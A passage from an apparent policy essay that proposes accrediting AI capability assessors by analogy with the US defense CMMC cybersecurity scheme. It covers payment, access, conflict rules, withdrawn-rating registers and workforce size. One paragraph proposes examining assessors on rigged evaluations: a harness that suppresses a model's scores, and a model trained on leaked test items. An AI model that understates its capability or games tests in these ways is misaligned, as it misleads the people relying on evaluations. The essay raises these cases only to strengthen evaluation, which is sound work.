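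The federal rule in eCFR's *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body* also requires checks on the bodies higher in the scheme. ISACA's part of the scheme has to comply with ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for certifying people. The Cyber AB has to comply with ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, and let foreign accreditation bodies or other peers assess its competence within 24 months of the department's approval. According to its undated web page *General Accreditation*, the Cyber AB is still pursuing recognition under this standard. The inspector general found that the department planned to rely on that standard alone for assurance about how firms get their authorization. Under that plan, the accreditor remains largely unchecked until its peers have assessed it.

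An AI scheme could use the same structure with a different standard for the firms. CMMC treats assessment firms as inspection bodies, which rely heavily on professional judgment. AI assessors are more like testing laboratories, which have a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17025. An accreditor uses that standard to confirm that a laboratory can carry out particular tests competently. One laboratory might qualify for cybersecurity tests and another for tests of office work, and nobody would first have to agree on a general scale of AI capability.

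AI assessors may also be easier to examine than lead appraisers. Lead appraisers can honestly disagree, but an examiner can give AI assessors a practical exam with a known answer. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of a set of tasks in a good setup. The examiner could give candidates the same model in a harness that discards its notes, so that it solves only 40 percent. Good candidates should suspect the setup, find the fault and report a score near 90 percent. In another exercise, the examiner could train a model on half of the test questions and see which candidates notice the leak.

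AI capability assessors will want to leave much of their work to AI. According to The Cyber AB, international inspection rules don't allow an AI tool to be the sole authority for a certification, and a person has to remain responsible. They should follow the same rule, since a model that grades another model may share its blind spots.

### Who should choose the assessor and pay

CMMC has the same weakness here as CMMI. The contractor picks an assessment firm from an online marketplace and pays it. The Cyber AB presents this as a strength because no government employee has to approve the deal.

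CMMC has firmer limits on consulting. Anyone who helped prepare a contractor for a CMMC assessment must wait three years before taking part in that contractor's level 2 assessment, while the CMMI Code sets no waiting period. Directors and employees who leave the Cyber AB must stay out of CMMC work for a year. Under eCFR's *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, assessment firms must keep their assessment records for six years, including a record of the organizations they have consulted for. An investigator can compare the consulting record with the list of clients the firm has assessed.

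For AI, a public body could collect a fee from every large developer, choose the assessor and pay it a fixed price. Central payment, random assignment and repeat measurements together made pollution auditors in Gujarat far more honest. With only three or four qualified firms to draw from, the assignment wouldn't be very random, but the developer would still lose the power to reward a lenient assessor. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, developers hire their own auditors.

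Another option is for government assessors to evaluate the most dangerous abilities, just as they conduct CMMC level 3 assessments. A tester such as the UK's AI Security Institute doesn't depend on developers for repeat business. But as long as access is voluntary, it needs their cooperation, which could make it reluctant to publish unwelcome results.

### What assessors should be able to see

CMMI teams and auditors work from documents and interviews, but an AI assessor needs more. To tell whether a model falls short of a safety threshold, the assessor has to run it without the safeguards that customers see, in a setup at least as good as the developer's own. The developer's records of earlier tests would also help, including tests it chose not to publish.

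According to Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois law requires a developer to give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of material it published in redacted form. An auditor could then read the complete results of a test, but not necessarily rerun it.

Wide access makes the assessor a target for thieves. CMMC therefore requires assessment firms to pass a level 2 assessment of their own computer systems, which the government carries out. The firms also undergo a review of foreign ownership, and their assessors undergo a background investigation. An AI assessor who handles an unprotected model would need at least as much scrutiny. But CMMC's background investigations take several months and have slowed the supply of new assessors, according to The Cyber AB. Assessors could limit the risk of theft by working on the developer's premises, using its computers,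 so that the model never leaves. They would then have to verify that the model on those computers is the one the developer sells.

### Who should check the assessors' work

The CMMI Institute decides which appraisals to audit and whether the result stands. CMMC has two further checks. A certified assessor at the assessment firm who isn't on the assessment team must observe the team's conduct and check the data before the firm submits them. The Defense Department can also investigate a doubtful certificate and send its own assessors. Under eCFR's *Government Roles and Responsibilities*, their result takes precedence if it differs from the firm's.

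The second layer improves on CMMI, where no second team rates the unit again. Repeating a rating would also cost much less for AI than for CMMI. A public body could repeat a random tenth of all ratings with its own questions and publish how often the results differed by more than chance would explain. Assessors wouldn't know in advance which ratings it would repeat.

CMMC also requires the Cyber AB to tell the department about a new misconduct investigation within 72 hours and to report the outcome within 15 business days of completing it. The CMMI Institute's policies contain no similar duty to report to an outside body. An AI accreditor should have one, because it could otherwise settle embarrassing cases quietly.

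### What to publish when a rating is withdrawn

The CMMI Institute removes withdrawn ratings from its website and appears to publish no list of them. Under CMMC, the buyer finds out when a contractor doesn't meet its level, because the buyer, the US defense department, runs the scheme. If government assessors find such a failure, the department marks the contractor as out of compliance in the database where it records suppliers' results.

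AI systems have millions of buyers and users, so only a public register would reach them. It should keep withdrawn ratings visible with a date and a reason, and the reason matters more than it does for CMMI:

- The developer changed the model, and the old rating no longer applies.
- Someone found errors in the test.
- The developer misled the assessor.
- The assessor did poor work or broke the rules.

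Errors in a test could cancel dozens of ratings on the same day, through no fault of any developer. If the register only said "withdrawn", readers might suspect a scandal where there was none, or miss a real one among the routine entries.

Secrecy is a fair concern when a full explanation would describe how to misuse a model, so in those cases the register could give the reason in general terms and leave the details to regulators. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Illinois law already sets rules on reporting, keeping and publishing audit results, so developers there will have to accept some disclosure.

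### Too few developers

The most serious objection to a separate profession may be that very few companies build frontier AI systems, whereas CMMI has thousands of clients. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year that need a rating, and five assessors spend three weeks on each one. That comes to 600 person-weeks a year, enough work for about 13 full-time assessors. Even if every rating took ten times as long, the profession would have only about 130 members.

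A market this small makes capture likely. If five firms shared the ten developers equally, each firm would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income. A CMMI partner averages about 17 appraisals a year, so it can more easily risk disappointing a client. Assessors would also know each other and the developers' staff personally, and many would hope to work for a developer one day.

Central payment would remove much of the financial pressure, since an assessment firm wouldn't lose income by displeasing a developer. The market could also extend beyond model developers. Hospitals, banks and government agencies build products on a few underlying models, and each product has its own tools and safeguards. A hospital may want to know whether its system can summarize patients' records reliably, however the underlying model scored elsewhere. Most certified assessors might do this work,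 while a small group specializes in frontier models.

Having few clients helps in one respect. CMMC stalled partly because thousands of small suppliers struggled to afford the bill. A frontier developer could easily afford $117,768, the top of the department's range.

### Too few qualified people

Many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. Fortune lists finding enough qualified auditors among the problems facing AVERI's plan. A strict rule on conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further. If a three-year ban like CMMC's applied to everyone who had worked for a developer, it would exclude the people with the most recent experience, and their knowledge would be out of date by the time the ban ended.

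The growth of CMMC suggests that people will train for a new profession if they expect work. Its certified assessors increased from 633 to more than 1,100 in about eight months. But a government can quickly discourage them. The Cyber AB warned that assessment firms would probably not survive another long wait for new rules. An AI scheme would do better to start with a modest requirement that lawmakers are unlikely to suspend than with an ambitious one they may have to withdraw.

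The conflict rules could also be narrower than a general ban. Former employees could assess other companies' models immediately, provided they had sold their shares in their old employer and its direct competitors. They would have to wait a few years before assessing their old employer's models. Funding needs similar care. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage says these donors want more accountability, which is plausible, and AVERI is a think tank that doesn't rate anyone. A firm that rated AI companies would have to disclose such gifts and probably refuse them.

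### A scale that isn't settled

Critics can reasonably say it is too early to accredit anyone, because researchers don't agree on what AI capability levels mean or which tests measure them. Accreditation might make weak tests look official. It might also make them harder to replace, since assessors who have paid for training in one method will resist switching to another.

CMMC had this problem even though cybersecurity is a much more settled subject. The department replaced its first version within about a year of publishing the interim rule, after contractors complained about cost and complexity. According to The Cyber AB, a contractor that makes a significant change to its network still needs a complete new assessment, which discourages improvements to security. The Cyber AB wants to let assessors examine only what has changed. AI developers change their systems far more often, so a scheme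 without partial assessments would either fall behind those changes or slow developers down.

The usual reply is that accreditation doesn't require a finished scale. Assessors could start by assessing individual abilities in specified setups, and audits like those in Illinois don't need a scale.

This reply doesn't work for a single overall level, because a scheme that offered one now would certify people to apply a standard that its own experts dispute. The first certificates could therefore list the kinds of test their holders may run and expire after a year or two, with a new practical exam for each renewal. This would cost more than CMMI's renewal by credits, but an assessor who learned to test models in 2024 and was never re-examined would be of little use in 2026.
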